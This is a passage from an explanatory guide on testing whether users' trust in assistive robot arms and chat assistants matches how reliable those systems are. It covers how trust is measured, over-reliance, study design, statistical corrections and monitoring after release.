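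Even a correctly calculated trust score doesn't show whether the trust is appropriate. If users give an arm 5.5 both when it chooses the right mode 95% of the time and when it does so only 60% of the time, their trust doesn't reflect its accuracy, and the high score is a reason for concern. A designer can check for this by testing a deliberately worse version and seeing whether trust falls.

The timing of a question about trust can change the answer. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, asked 40 people in a driving simulator how much they trusted the automation, eight times in each drive of about 15 minutes. When the car swerved into the next lane, trust fell at once but later recovered fully, so a questionnaire given only at the end could have missed the drop.

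Ebinger and colleagues found that the timing of a failure made no difference to its effect on trust. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether early or late failures do more damage, which Ebinger and colleagues attribute to how those studies measured trust. For example, suppose trust stands at 6, drops to 3 after a failure, and regains one point with each later rating. If the failure comes after the second of eight ratings, the last rating is 6. If it comes after the sixth, the last rating is 4, so the late failure looks worse. But if we add up the points lost across all the ratings, the early failure looks worse, with 6 points lost against 5, because the session ends before trust has fully recovered from the late failure.

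Averages can also hide groups that react differently. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked 51 people to report every rise or fall in their trust while they supervised simulated search robots. About 59% responded in a fairly balanced way to good and bad performance, 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the opposite. If a third of users lose 1.5 points of trust after a change and the rest gain 0.75, the average stays the same. Williams and colleagues also warn that frequent questions can disrupt the task, so a designer might ask about trust only before a change, just after it, and at the end.

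### Reliance when the system is wrong

A better test of appropriate trust is how people respond to the system's mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A designer needs to measure both, because a user who accepts all advice would show no under-reliance.

With a robotic arm, the designer can tell the participant which object to reach for and have the system head for the wrong one in some trials, at low speed and with an empty gripper. Over-reliance is the share of those trials in which the participant lets the arm continue. With a chat assistant, the participant should answer the question alone first, then again after seeing the assistant's answer. Otherwise, the designer can't tell whether the assistant persuaded the participant or the participant already agreed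 with it. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step method.

A system's earlier record can affect whether people defer to it, if they are told when it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model. At the end of one experiment, the model argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident about. When participants had learned after each earlier question whether the model was right, 67% gave in if it had always been right, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

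Test designers should place some of the system's mistakes after a long run of good performance, when users are least likely to expect them. They should also give participants only the feedback they would get in real use. If a test of a chat assistant marked each of its answers as right or wrong, users would look more careful than they are in real use, when nobody marks the answers.

### Mistakes that can hide the problem

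The easiest way to spoil a test of silent changes is to let participants practise with those changes first. Belsare and colleagues let participants try every version beforehand and told them which one they were using. That is reasonable for comparing displays, but here it would remove participants' surprise at the first change. *Visual Proactivity* (2026), an experiment with people walking near a robot, had participants practise with a neutral behaviour that was left out of the analysis. They were told nothing beforehand about how the robot chose its path. For the arm, participants can practise in table mode only.

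The order of the versions also matters, because Kronhardt and colleagues' participants were much slower with whichever adaptive mapping they used first. Four orders are enough to balance the versions in the first table: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each version then appears once in every position and follows each of the others once. Half of the participants also experience their first change without a signal and half with one, so the designer can compare their first reactions. Averages over the whole session can't replace this comparison, because someone who has already heard "gripper mode" at 10 cm may know the rule by the time they try a version without the voice.

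Questions about the controls can also prompt participants to watch for changes, so the first change should come before the first question. Later, the designer can mix in questions about other things, such as which objects are on the table. Varying the timing across trials also helps, since people learn to expect a change that always comes at the same moment.

Participants still need to know enough to consent. Jones and colleagues told people that the study involved some deception and that they would get a full explanation afterwards. When testing an assistive arm, the designer can tell participants that its behaviour may vary and show all of them how to stop it.

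Four versions can be paired in six ways, so testing every pair on six measures makes 36 comparisons. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 84%. The designer should choose one main measure and one main comparison before collecting data, and correct the rest for multiple comparisons. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

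Whether a result is significant can also depend on how many comparisons the researchers correct for. Belsare and colleagues found one significant gain in trust, with a p-value of 0.008, or 0.033 after Holm's correction, which implies that they corrected for only the four comparisons within that task. Correcting for all eight across both tasks would give about 0.066, above the significance threshold.

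Finally, studies often recruit the wrong participants. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. The main experiments on automatic mode switching and adaptive mappings used people without motor impairments. Such participants can help find obvious faults early, but they can't show whether a user with weak hands can recover from a wrong mode.

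Intended users may be hard to recruit, but a small group can still give clear results if each person answers many questions. Someone guessing between two answers gets at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so a participant who scores that high very probably can predict the arm. The designer can report each person's result instead of relying on an average.

### Testing after release

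A small test can't rule out rare accidents. If none of ten participants spills a drink after a mode change, the true share of users who would spill one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The designer therefore has to keep tracking accidents after people take the arm home.

With the user's consent, the arm can log whether they undo an automatic change, push the opposite way or stop the arm within about three seconds of the change. A rise from 4 to 9 such reactions per 100 changes after an update would justify an investigation. A low rate is harder to interpret, because people who have switched the assistance off have nothing to undo. The designer should also track how often people switch the assistance off, and occasionally ask them to predict what a push will do.

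Before each update, the designer can run the same recorded inputs through the old and new software. If 30 out of 1,000 inputs now produce a different movement, the designer should review those changes and perhaps announce them. A replay can't show how users would react, so some people should then try the update, including experienced users with habits from the old version. For a chat assistant, the designer has to run each saved prompt several times, because the answers vary even when the model stays the same.

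People may also use a system differently after a few weeks. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) followed six blind people who used a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum in three separate weeks. When people blocked the way, users could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot ask. At first, users explored the robot's functions. Later they used them more purposefully, increasingly having the robot ask in noisy or crowded places and speaking up themselves in quieter ones. Earlier research had found that people preferred to handle such interactions themselves, so a designer who tested only first impressions might have dropped a function that people came to value. But with six people and no comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of experience from differences between the visits.

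Long studies like this are still rare. The 2025 experiments by Ebinger and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues tracked trust closely, but only within short sessions. None of these studies followed users' trust in an assistive arm through months of use and software updates. Until one does, a designer can repeat the prediction test after a week, after a month and after every update that changes what a push does.
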